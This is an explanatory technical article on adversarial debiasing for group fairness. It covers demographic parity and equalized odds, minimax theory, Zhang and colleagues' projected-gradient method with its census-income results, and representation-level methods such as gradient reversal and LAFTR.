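# Adversarial debiasing as a two-player zero-sum game: training neural networks under fairness constraints

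## Group fairness criteria and zero-sum games

Adversarial debiasing trains a neural network so that its decisions do not depend, in some specified sense, on a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training changes those weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Adversarial debiasing sets a second player against the predictor, the network that does the main task. In one family of methods, the second player is another network, the attribute adversary, which learns to guess the protected attribute from what the predictor computes. In the other, it is a multiplier player, which penalizes each breach of a fairness rule and increases the penalty for as long as the breach lasts. Lending is one field of use, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists adversarial debiasing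 among the methods for finding a less discriminatory alternative to a credit model.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting the protected attribute from the data and training as usual, because other features predict the attribute. A standard example is the Adult dataset, which comes from the US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One column records family relationship and includes the values "husband" and "wife". Sharma finds that "husband" is a proxy for male and "wife" for female, and *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) drops the column because these two values predict sex almost perfectly.

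Dropping one column is not enough to hide the protected attribute, because the remaining features can reveal it jointly even if none does so alone. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured this by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. They reported the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a set of US criminal records, and 0.68 for race in Folktables, a newer census collection. For sex in a collection of medical images of the chest, which have no column to delete, it was 0.998.

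The same researchers also showed that a model can learn biased labels through such proxies. They took the women in the Adult training data who earned more than $50,000 and relabelled a fifth of them as low earners, then trained a classifier without sex as an input and tested it on unaltered data. Without the relabelling, the share of high earners correctly identified was 8 percentage points higher among men than among women. The gap grew to 21 points with a fifth of the high-earning women relabelled, and to 55 with all of them relabelled. In Folktables, where the proxies are weak, relabelling every positive case in the disadvantaged group widened the gap only from 5 points to 9.

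Ceccon and colleagues find that deleting proxies reduces the damage from biased labels, but proxies often carry legitimate information too. Sharma flags education as a proxy for one racial category in Californian census data, and removing it lowers the AUC of an income predictor from 0.896 to 0.887. This small loss comes from removing only one feature.

### Three criteria on one table

If the inputs cannot guarantee fairness, the requirement has to fall on the outputs. Write A for the protected attribute, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value. Hardt and colleagues define three criteria for two groups:

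- Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Each group receives positive predictions at the same rate.
- Equalized odds: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both y = 1 and y = 0. Each group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.
- Equal opportunity: the same equation for y = 1 only, so that just the true positive rates must match.

Take an invented lender with 100 male and 100 female applicants. A positive prediction is an approved loan.

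| | Would repay: approved | Would repay: refused | Would default: approved | Would default: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Women | 32 | 8 | 6 | 54 |

The true positive rate is 48/60 = 80% for men and 32/40 = 80% for women, so equal opportunity holds. The false positive rate is 12/40 = 30% for men and 6/60 = 10% for women, so equalized odds fails. Men who would default are three times as likely to be approved as women who would default. The approval rates are 60% for men and 38% for women, a gap of 22 percentage points, so demographic parity also fails.

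Suppose the lender refuses eight more of the men who would default. Both false positive rates are then 10% and equalized odds holds, but 52% of men and 38% of women get loans. If both groups have true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the approval rates are 0.6t + 0.4f for men and 0.4t + 0.6f for women. These are equal only when t = f, which means that people who would repay and people who would default have the same chance of a loan. Whenever the positive outcome is more common in one group, a designer who wants a useful model has to choose between equalized odds and equal approval rates.

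Hardt and colleagues argue for equalized odds and equal opportunity, and they make two objections to demographic parity. First, it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other. The lender could approve 50 men, all of whom would repay, and pick 50 women by lottery. The approval rates would match exactly, but the true positive rate would be 83% for men and about 50% for women. Second, demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y, which always satisfies equalized odds, whenever the groups differ in their rate of Y = 1. In Adult, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, so a model that never made a mistake would miss demographic parity by 20 points.

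The second objection depends on the labels being accurate. If Y records arrests, and police patrol poor neighbourhoods more heavily, then a predictor that matches Y exactly will reproduce the pattern of policing. Ceccon and colleagues accordingly regard demographic parity as most relevant where reliable ground truth is hard to get, as in hiring, credit and criminal justice. They consider equal opportunity better suited to medicine, where diagnoses are reasonably accurate and a missed one does serious harm. This seems right, so the choice of criterion depends on a judgement about the data that no training method can supply.

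### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A single payoff function f(x, y) can then describe both players' outcomes, with one player choosing x to minimize it and the other choosing y to maximize it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Matching pennies is the usual example. Two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a coin. If the faces match, Odd pays Even a penny; otherwise Even pays Odd. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always rather have turned the coin over. The order of play also matters, because a player who must show first loses a penny to an opponent who can choose a face in response.

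The players can also randomise. If Even shows heads with probability p and Odd with probability q, the expected payment to Even is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). When either player sets the probability at one half, the expected payment is zero whatever the other does, so p = q = 1/2 is an equilibrium, and neither player is put at a disadvantage by revealing their probabilities in advance. This equilibrium is called mixed because the players randomise, whereas in a pure equilibrium each player uses one definite strategy.

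The minimax theorem generalises this. For any payoff function,

max over y of min over x of f(x, y) ≤ min over x of max over y of f(x, y),

since the player who moves second has the advantage of knowing the other's move. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides are equal for games like matching pennies with randomised strategies, and later versions of the theorem extend the result to any continuous f that meets two conditions. The strategy sets must be compact and convex: closed, bounded, and containing every average of their members. And f must be convex in x and concave in y. Convex means that the value at the average of two points is never above the average of the two values; concave means that it is never below.

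A small example shows how the second condition can fail. Let the minimiser choose x and the maximiser choose y, both between 0 and 1, with payoff (x − y)². The minimiser wants the numbers to be close and the maximiser wants them far apart. If the maximiser must commit first, the minimiser picks the same number and the payoff is 0. If the minimiser must commit first, the best choice is 1/2, and the maximiser picks either 0 or 1 for a payoff of 1/4. The two values differ because (x − y)² is convex in y, whereas the theorem requires it to be concave. Randomising makes the values equal in this game also. If the maximiser tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1, the minimiser's best choice is 1/2, and the value is 1/4 in either order.

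Neural networks do not meet the conditions, because their loss is not convex in the weights. Take a network with two hidden units, the intermediate nodes between input and output, and swap the units along with all their connections. The new weights compute the same function and so have the same loss. But averaging the old and new weights makes the two units identical, so the network behaves as if it had only one, and its loss is usually higher. If the loss were convex, the average could not have a higher loss than the two sets of weights it came from. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, note that payoffs in deep learning are very commonly neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser, which puts them outside the scope of the classical algorithms.

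A game between networks may therefore have no pure equilibrium, and gradient training may circle without settling. Yet simple gradient methods often converge in practice, as Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) note in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*. They prove convergence for a class of games between two-layer networks whose payoff is convex-concave in the networks' outputs, though not in their weights. The proof requires hidden layers whose width grows with the cube of the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, the cube is a trillion, so the theorem may help explain why training sometimes works, but it is not a practical guarantee of convergence.

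### The two fairness games

Let θ stand for the predictor's weights and T(θ) for its task loss. An attribute adversary with weights φ receives the predictor's output and guesses A. Its loss D(θ, φ) is high when the guesses are bad. The players' aims are:

- predictor: minimise T(θ) − α D(θ, φ) over θ
- adversary: minimise D(θ, φ) over φ

The researcher fixes α in advance. Because α is positive, the predictor gains both from doing its task well and from making the adversary fail. *A Tale of Fairness Revisited* (2021) uses this form, with λ in place of α, for a model that predicts reoffending and an adversary that guesses race from the model's score.

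As written, the two objectives do not sum to zero, but they are equivalent to a zero-sum game with payoff V(θ, φ) = T(θ) − α D(θ, φ), which the predictor minimises and the adversary maximises. Because T(θ) does not depend on φ and α is positive, the adversary maximises V by minimising D(θ, φ), which is already its objective. Each player's best response to the other is therefore unchanged.

It helps to see what the predictor faces when the adversary plays perfectly. Let D be the usual log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the adversary gave to the correct group. The lowest loss any adversary can reach is then the uncertainty about A that remains once the output is known, which equals H(A) − I(A; output). Here H(A) is the uncertainty about A at the start, and the mutual information I is the amount by which the output reduces it. Substituting this into V gives

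T(θ) + α I(A; output) − α H(A).

The last term is constant, so the predictor minimises its task loss plus α times the information its output carries about the protected attribute. That information is zero exactly when output and attribute are independent. With two groups of equal size, the adversary's loss is then ln 2, about 0.69, the same as from guessing. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016) gives the corresponding result that if some classifier is both optimal for the task and independent of the attribute, the minimax solution is such a classifier. Often no such classifier exists, and α then sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence. A real adversary is weaker than the perfect one, so estimates based on its loss understate the information present.

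The game with a multiplier player starts from an explicit list of constraints. For each constraint g, let v_g(θ) be the violation, positive when the model breaks the constraint and zero or negative when it complies. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, describe the standard treatment, a payoff called the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = T(θ) + Σ λ_g v_g(θ), with every λ_g ≥ 0.

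The predictor minimises L over θ and the multiplier player maximises the same L over λ, so the game is zero-sum from the start. Suppose the invented lender tolerates a gap of 5 points between false positive rates. The gap in the table is 20 points, so v = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The multiplier player changes λ in proportion to v, say by 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 per step, which gives the gap increasing weight in the predictor's loss. Once the gap is below 5 points, v is negative and λ falls, but never below zero.

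The multiplier player can raise the payoff without limit if the model violates a constraint, but cannot raise it above the task loss T(θ) if the model satisfies them all. The predictor's best strategy is therefore to minimize task loss among the models that satisfy every constraint. In practice, the multipliers need an upper bound because the theory requires bounded strategy sets. If that bound is too low, the predictor may do better by violating a constraint and accepting the penalty.

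The Lagrangian is linear in λ, and therefore concave, however complicated the network is, so only the predictor's side violates the minimax conditions. With an attribute adversary, both sides do. For smooth payoffs that are concave for the maximiser, known algorithms find a local solution in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) show in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that when the payoff is neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser, any algorithm can need exponentially many evaluations of the payoff and its gradient just to find a point where neither player can improve much by a small move. These are worst-case results, and fairness constraints on rates are not smooth, so the Lagrangian's advantage is partly theoretical.

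### Information or outcomes

The larger difference is that an attribute adversary responds to information about the protected attribute, even if no decision uses it, while a multiplier player responds only to differences in outcomes between groups.

The adversary and the multiplier player can disagree in either direction. Suppose a credit model scores approved men 0.9 and approved women 0.8, refused men 0.2 and refused women 0.1, and its approval and error rates are the same for both sexes. No constraint is violated, so the multiplier player has nothing to penalize, but an adversary given the scores can identify every applicant's sex. The earlier lender, which picks 50 men carefully and 50 women by lottery, shows the reverse. Its yes-or-no decisions carry no information about sex, so an adversary given those decisions can only guess, but a multiplier on the true positive rate would penalize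 the gap of 33 points. The adversary could also detect this gap if it received the true outcome, which would change the criterion it tests from demographic parity to equalized odds.

The guarantees also differ in scope. If a network's hidden representation, the vector of activations passed to its final layers, is truly independent of the attribute, then any decision computed from that vector satisfies demographic parity, including decisions not anticipated during training. A multiplier player controls only the rates it has constraints for, and only for the decision rule being trained. In *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish explicit methods, which add a fairness measure to the training objective, from implicit ones, which remove information about the attribute from the representation. They caution that whether an implicit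 method scores well on a fairness measure depends on the measure and the downstream task.

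## An adversary that reads the model's predictions: census income, 2018

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell trained a model to predict income from the Adult census data against an adversary that predicts a protected attribute from the model's output. The method is still widely used. In *BiMi Sheets* (2025), Defrance, Bied and colleagues list versions of it in two well-known fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn. They add that researchers often compare new methods only with a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019.

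### The adversary's inputs select the criterion

The predictor has task loss T(θ) and the adversary has loss D(θ, φ), as in the game described above. What the adversary sees determines the fairness criterion:

- For demographic parity, the adversary sees only the prediction.
- For equalized odds, it sees the prediction and the true outcome.
- For equal opportunity, it trains only on people whose true outcome is positive.

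Equalized odds, the second test, is more lenient on an accurate model because its adversary also receives the true income. Most high earners in Adult are men, so true income alone lets the adversary predict sex better than chance. The predictor cannot change that, but it can remove any further information about sex that its prediction adds. Once the prediction adds none, equalized odds holds. Under demographic parity the adversary does not receive the true income, so the predictor is penalized even for correctly predicting who earns more.

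The adversary receives the model's continuous score instead of its yes-or-no decision, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the decision, which leaves no useful gradient for training. This makes the test stricter than the fairness criterion, which applies only to decisions. In the earlier credit model, for example, sex could be predicted from the scores even though approval rates were the same for men and women.

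### What the projection prevents

Write ∇T and ∇D for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the predictor's weights. Ordinary gradient training on the zero-sum payoff T − αD moves the weights against ∇T − α∇D. Zhang and colleagues insert another term and move them against

∇T − proj(∇T) − α∇D, where proj(∇T) = [(∇T · ∇D) / (∇D · ∇D)] ∇D.

The projection is the part of ∇T that lies along ∇D, and it counts as zero when ∇D is zero.

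Suppose the predictor has two weights, the task loss has gradient ∇T = (3, 1), the adversary's loss has gradient ∇D = (2, 0), and α = 1. A small step changes each loss by the inner product of the step and that loss's gradient. The ordinary rule gives ∇T − α∇D = (1, 1), so with step size η the weights move by −η(1, 1). The task loss falls by 4η, but the adversary's loss also falls, by 2η, because here the change that best improves the income prediction also reveals sex.

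Subtracting the projection, (3, 0), changes the update to (−2, 1), so the weights move by η(2, −1) and the adversary's loss rises by 4η. The loss always rises under this rule, at least for small steps, because the projection cancels the ∇T · ∇D term and leaves a change of +ηα‖∇D‖². Under the ordinary rule, the loss falls whenever ∇T · ∇D is greater than α‖∇D‖².

Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, derive the same identity and describe data on which the ordinary rule fails. If nearly everyone in one group has the unfavourable outcome, a model becomes more accurate by treating the groups differently, and the task gradient overwhelms the fairness term at every step. They also compared the two rules on Adult, using the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates. Gradient descent without the projection reached a high ratio early in training,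 but the ratio then fell quickly. With the projection, the ratio ended much higher. Their adversary's loss includes a direct penalty on the difference between the groups' scores, so this is good evidence for the projection but not a test of the 2018 method.

The projection can make the predictor increase the payoff T − αD, which it minimises in the zero-sum game. In the example, the task loss rises by 5η and the payoff by η. The update equals ∇T − (α + k)∇D, with k = (∇T · ∇D) / (∇D · ∇D). A zero-sum payoff combines the two losses in a fixed ratio, but here the ratio is α + k, which changes from step to step because k depends on both players' current weights. Since the adversary still minimises D alone, a shared payoff would have to be some function of θ minus a fixed multiple of D, and no fixed multiple reproduces k. The two players still have opposed aims, but the predictor no longer descends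 any payoff that the adversary climbs. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, by contrast, trains both networks on a single value function.

The change also affects where training can stop. Under the ordinary rule, the predictor stops changing where ∇T = α∇D, so α sets the trade-off between the two objectives. Under the projected rule, the terms ∇T − proj(∇T) and α∇D are perpendicular and cannot cancel, so training can stop only where ∇D and ∇T are both zero. If the most accurate model reveals sex, there is usually no such point, and training stops only because the steps shrink.

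When ∇T · ∇D is negative, an ordinary step on the task loss would already raise the adversary's loss. The projection still removes the component of ∇T along ∇D, so the predictor loses progress on both of its aims.

### What follows if the adversary is fooled

The argument for the method is based on entropy. As shown above, the best possible adversary's log loss is H(A) minus the information the output carries about A. If an optimal adversary that sees only the prediction still has a loss of H(A), the prediction carries no information about A and so satisfies demographic parity.

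For equalized odds, the benchmark is H(A | Y), the uncertainty about sex that remains once the true income is known. In the Adult test set, where a third of the people are women, H(A) is 0.636 and H(A | Y) is 0.611. The difference of 0.025 is the information that true income gives about sex, which equalized odds does not restrict, so when a predictor satisfies equalized odds, the best adversary has a loss of 0.611.

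A weak adversary can miss a relationship between the model's predictions and the protected attribute. If it can fit only straight lines, for example, its failure to predict the attribute rules out only a linear relationship.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proposition about training. It assumes that D is smooth, convex in the adversary's weights φ and concave in the predictor's weights θ, and that training converges to some pair θ\*, φ\*. Let θ₀ be weights that make the prediction the same for everyone, and let φ₀ be the best adversary among those that ignore the prediction. Then:

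1. D(θ\*, φ₀) ≥ D(θ\*, φ\*), because otherwise the adversary would move toward φ₀.
2. D(θ\*, φ\*) ≥ D(θ₀, φ\*), because otherwise the predictor could raise the adversary's loss by moving toward θ₀, and the projection stops the task loss from holding it back.
3. D(θ₀, φ\*) ≥ D(θ₀, φ₀), because φ₀ is the best response to a constant prediction.
4. D(θ₀, φ₀) = D(θ\*, φ₀), because φ₀ ignores the prediction.

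The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. In particular, D(θ\*, φ\*) = D(θ\*, φ₀), which means the adversary gains nothing by reading the prediction.

The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions, including convergence. Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks violate the conditions on D. The proof also requires concavity in θ, which fails even without hidden layers. If the predictor's score is linear in its weights and the adversary is a logistic regression on that score, the log loss is convex in θ. Celis and Keswani later proved a convergence rate for a projected update of this kind, but they update both sets of weights to increase the same concave function, so their result does not cover players with opposing objectives.

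Nor does the proposition promise a useful model. The constant predictor θ₀ satisfies its conclusion perfectly.

### A negative weight on the protected variable

Zhang and colleagues use a small artificial dataset to show what the adversary does to a model. For each person, they set the protected variable r to 0 or 1 with equal probability and draw a hidden quantity v from a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1. They then create two noisy copies of v, called u and w, by adding noise with variance 1 to each. The predictor takes r and u as inputs and predicts whether w is above zero.

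Ordinary logistic regression learns roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ turns a score into a probability. It uses the group label r directly, as it should if only accuracy matters. The other input, u, is a proxy for r because it averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Adding an adversary trained to recover r from the prediction changes the model to σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The negative weight on r exactly offsets the difference in average u between the groups, since u − r has mean 0 and variance 2 in both.

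For two people with u = 1, one with r = 0 and the other with r = 1, the ordinary model predicts probabilities of 0.67 and 0.80, close to the true values of 0.66 and 0.79. The debiased model predicts 0.77 and 0.65, so the person who is less likely to have a positive outcome gets the higher score. Demographic parity requires an adjustment like this whenever the groups differ in their outcomes, and the model can make it only because it receives r as an input. A logistic model that received only u would have to give everyone the same score to satisfy parity.

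The same update works when the protected variable is continuous. Zhang and colleagues applied it to word analogies, representing each word as a list of numbers. The protected variable was the component of the answer along a "gender direction". Before training against the adversary, the top completions of "he is to she as doctor is to" were nurse, nanny and fiancée. Afterwards they were nurse, obstetrician and pediatrician. The comparison covers a single analogy, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

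### The test on Adult

For the census test the predictor was a plain logistic regression, so the best-known result for this method involves no hidden layers at all. The inputs included sex, and the criterion was equalized odds. The adversary first computed

s = σ((1 + |c|) σ⁻¹(ŷ)),

where ŷ is the predicted probability of a high income and c is a number that the adversary learns. A large c pushes s toward 0 or 1, so the adversary can come close to reading the yes-or-no decision. It then guessed sex from a weighted sum of s, sy and s(1 − y), plus a constant, where y is the true outcome.

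Zhang and colleagues consider this adversary powerful enough to detect any departure from equalized odds, but it is weaker than the optimal adversary in the entropy argument. When s is near 0, all three terms vanish and the adversary predicts sex identically for high and low earners, although high earners are much more likely to be men.

Training initially got stuck in local minima, often producing models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by setting α to √t at training step t and shrinking the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t to avoid divergence. By step 10,000, α is 100 and the step size is a ten-thousandth of its initial value. The weight on fairness relative to accuracy grows without limit, but the product of α and the step size goes to zero.

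They trained one model with the adversary and one without. Overall accuracy was 86.0% without the adversary and 84.5% with it. For comparison, a model that predicted a low income for everyone would score 76.4% on this test set and satisfy equalized odds exactly. The table gives the results for the 5,421 women and 10,860 men in the test set, with the number of errors in parentheses. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

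| | Women, no adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, no adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% (120) | 6.5% (313) | 9.2% (697) | 7.0% (533) |
| False negative rate | 44.9% (265) | 44.6% (263) | 36.7% (1,194) | 43.5% (1,416) |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |

The method succeeded by its own criterion. The gap in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant (p = 0.25 and 0.62, respectively). For false negatives, this is weak evidence that the gap has closed, because the test set contains only 590 high-earning women. The margin of error on that gap is about 4 points either way, so the data are compatible with a real difference of 5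 points.

The false negative rates converged almost entirely because the model got worse for men, a pattern known as levelling down. Before debiasing, the model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, which is the disparity most people would want to repair. Afterwards it correctly identified 327 high-earning women, up from 325, but missed 222 more high-earning men.

The debiased model produced 164 fewer false positives for men than the ordinary model and 193 more for women, whose false positives rose by a factor of 2.6. Altogether it made 249 more errors, and 191 of them concerned women, who are a third of the test set. Whether the extra false positives hurt those women depends on how the predictions are used. If a high predicted income leads to a loan offer, some women will be glad of the loan and others will end up with debts they cannot repay.

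The last row shows how often positive predictions were right. Before debiasing, they were right about three times in four for either sex. Afterwards they were right only about half the time for women, and slightly more often than before for men. Some such gap is unavoidable because low-earning women outnumber high-earning women by eight to one, while the ratio for men is little more than two to one. Among women, a false positive rate of 6.5% therefore produces almost as many wrong positives as right ones. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) that equalizing error rates generally conflicts with making positive predictions equally reliable when outcomes differ between groups. On Adult, with a different training method, they cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.08, but the gap in the reliability of positive predictions widened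 from 0.18 to 0.40.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their results with those of Beutel and colleagues (2017), whose adversary took a hidden layer as input. That model left gaps of about 15 points in false positive rates and 7 in false negative rates, but it missed only 8% of high-earning women and 15% of high-earning men. The two models make such different kinds of error that the smaller gaps in Zhang and colleagues' model are not enough to show which is better.

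### Reruns and variants

Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is "hard to get right and often touchy", and that it diverges quickly with the wrong settings. A later example in *Adversarial Mitigation*, a user guide for the Fairlearn toolkit, supports this warning. In the guide's first run, Fairlearn's version of the method is trained on Adult at the default settings, with demographic parity as the goal. The model predicts a high income for 2% of women and 52% of men. This 49-point gap is far larger than the 17-point gap in the 2018 model that had no adversary.

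The guide then follows the advice to increase α as √t while shrinking the steps. Accuracy is 80.1%, but the model has overcorrected and now favours women, predicting a high income for 26% of them and 13% of men. A nearly identical script in Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* produces a model that favours men, predicting a high income for 10% of them and 7% of women, with an accuracy of 80.6%.

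The guide also warns of collapse, in which the predictor gives everyone the same answer. Celis and Keswani observed this with the AIF360 version after altering the income labels in Adult to create datasets where income correlated more strongly with sex. On the three datasets with the strongest correlation, the model predicted a low income for everyone. A constant answer gives an adversary no information about sex, so the fairness part of the training objective doesn't discourage it.

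*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer (2025)* reports that, over repeated runs on Adult, adversarial debiasing averaged 81.6% accuracy with a demographic parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 points. A simple penalty on the parity gap, with no adversary, reached 82.4% accuracy and a gap of 1.3 points. These averages could understate how well adversarial debiasing performs, because the paper proposes a competing method and may not have given this baseline the extensive tuning it needs. The wide spread between runs is harder to explain this way. *Bias Begins with Data (2025)*, which compares debiasing methods across many datasets, finds that adversarial debiasing tends to rank well, though its rank varies considerably and it often loses a lot of predictive performance in exchange for fairness.

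Some later versions drop the projection. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained a network to screen emergency patients for COVID-19, with an adversary that guessed ethnicity from the prediction and the true diagnosis. Their predictor minimises T + T/D − αD. The T/D term is large when the adversary does well, which adds pressure against it early in training. The whole expression rises as D falls, so an adversary that minimises its loss D also maximises the predictor's loss. The T/D term therefore leaves the game zero-sum in effect, unlike the projection.

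They tested the model on patients from four English hospital groups and measured how much the true positive rate varied across ethnic groups. At Oxford, which had supplied the training data, the standard deviation of that rate fell from 0.039 to 0.022. At the other three it fell by only 0.001, for instance from 0.049 to 0.048 at Portsmouth. The model's overall ability to tell infected from uninfected patients hardly changed. The training data contained 701 confirmed infections, of which 25 were in Black patients and 22 in South Asian patients. With so few infected patients from these groups, an adversary that must assess the prediction separately for infected and uninfected patients has very little to learn from.

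## An adversary that reads the hidden representation: the LAFTR model

An adversary that reads only a model's predictions protects only those predictions. The hidden representation behind them usually carries more information, and an organisation may share it with others who train their own models on it. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) therefore let the adversary read the representation itself in their LAFTR model, which they introduced in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. They prove that a strong enough adversary limits the unfairness of every classifier built on the representation.

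### From gradient reversal to fair representations

The technique comes from domain adaptation, in which a network learns from labelled data of one kind and must work on unlabelled data of another. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, divided such a network into a feature extractor, which computes the representation, and a label predictor, which classifies it. They added a domain classifier that predicts from the representation which dataset an image came from. If its predictions are no better than chance, the two datasets have similar representations, so a label predictor trained on one should also work on the other.

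The feature extractor must raise the domain classifier's loss while the domain classifier lowers it, but standard training software lowers one loss for all weights together. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the two. One training step runs as follows:

1. On the forward pass, the layer leaves the representation unchanged, and both classifiers make their predictions.
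2. On the backward pass, the domain classifier's weights move so as to lower its own loss.
3. The gradient of that loss then reaches the reversal layer, which multiplies it by −α.
4. The feature extractor's weights follow the sum of this reversed gradient and the ordinary gradient from the label predictor.

Suppose that increasing one feature raises the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.3. Without the layer, the rates add up to 0.5, so training reduces the feature, which lowers both losses. With α = 1, the layer turns 0.3 into −0.3. The sum becomes −0.1, so training increases the feature, which raises the domain loss more than the label loss. The feature extractor descends T − αD, the same zero-sum payoff as before, with the source of the data in place of the protected attribute.

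Ganin and Lempitsky raised α gradually from 0 to 1, because an untrained domain classifier gives noisy gradients. They trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on such digits blended into colour photographs. Its accuracy was 57.5% without the domain classifier and 81.5% with it. A network trained on labelled blended digits reached 98.9%. The method failed to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

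A later version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), inspired *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015), which replaces the two datasets with two demographic groups. Its model has four networks: an encoder that computes the representation, a decoder that reconstructs the input from it, a predictor for the main task, and an adversary that guesses the group. Training alternates between updating the adversary and updating the other three. On the Adult dataset and on about 100,000 US hospital records, the model usually balanced accuracy and demographic parity better than an earlier method that represents people by clusters.

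Edwards and Storkey also found it difficult in practice that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder weak gradients, while one that is too poor gives it uninformative gradients. According to Madras and colleagues, Beutel and colleagues (2017) later showed that the levels of fairness this algorithm reaches can vary with the balance of demographic groups in the training data.

### Owners, vendors and a new loss

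Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who supplies representations to vendors without knowing what the vendors will use them to predict. An indifferent vendor cares only about accuracy, while an adversarial one tries to discriminate. If the owner can remove the information that discrimination requires, nobody needs to monitor the vendors.

LAFTR keeps Edwards and Storkey's four networks. Let T be the classifier's task loss, R the decoder's reconstruction error and S the adversary's score, which is high when its guesses are good. The payoff is

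V = w₁T + w₂R + w₃S.

The encoder, classifier and decoder minimise V, and the adversary maximises it. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fixed in advance. The owner can set w₁ to zero if there is no main task, or w₂ to zero if there is only one. The decoder also receives the protected attribute, so it can reconstruct the input well even if the representation does not contain that attribute.

The new element is the score. Write Z for the representation and h(Z) for the adversary's guess, 0 or 1. For demographic parity,

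S(h) = Pr(h = 0 | A = 0) + Pr(h = 1 | A = 1) − 1.

This is the adversary's accuracy on one group plus its accuracy on the other, minus 1. It is 0 for an adversary that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. The corresponding loss, which Madras and colleagues call group-normalised, averages the errors within each group before adding them, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

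They illustrate the difference from log loss with a representation of a single bit:

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

An adversary trained on log loss assigns A = 1 a probability of 40% when Z = 1 and about 3% when Z = 0. Both are below one half, so it always predicts A = 0, and its group-normalised score is 0. But a vendor who approves everyone with Z = 1 approves 40% of the small group and about 3% of the large one, a gap of 37 percentage points. An adversary that maximises the group-normalised score predicts A = Z and scores 0.37, equal to the gap.

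Log loss does reflect this information, since the best log loss is 0.167 with the bit and 0.199 without it. But the difference is only 0.03 because the small group makes up a twentieth of the data. Removing a large disparity therefore improves the encoder's objective only slightly.

Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the group-normalised score can be difficult to optimise with gradients. So for training they replace the yes-or-no guess with a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of a randomised guess.

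### Why the adversary's score bounds the gap

Take any classifier g that a vendor might build on Z, and let its demographic parity gap be

Δ(g) = |Pr(g = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(g = 1 | A = 1)|.

The theorem says that Δ(g) ≤ S(h\*), where h\* is the adversary with the highest possible score. The proof turns the vendor's classifier into an adversary:

1. Suppose group 0 receives positive predictions more often. Let the adversary guess group 0 whenever g = 1 and group 1 whenever g = 0, so that h = 1 − g.
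2. Its accuracy on group 0 is Pr(g = 1 | A = 0), and its accuracy on group 1 is 1 − Pr(g = 1 | A = 1).
3. Adding these and subtracting 1 gives S(h) = Pr(g = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(g = 1 | A = 1) = Δ(g).
4. The best adversary scores at least as well as this one, so S(h\*) ≥ Δ(g).

If group 1 receives positive predictions more often, h = g works the same way. The hypothetical lender above approved 60% of men and 38% of women. An adversary that guesses "man" for every approved applicant and "woman" for every refused one correctly identifies 60% of the men and 62% of the women. Its score is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.22, which is the gap in approval rates.

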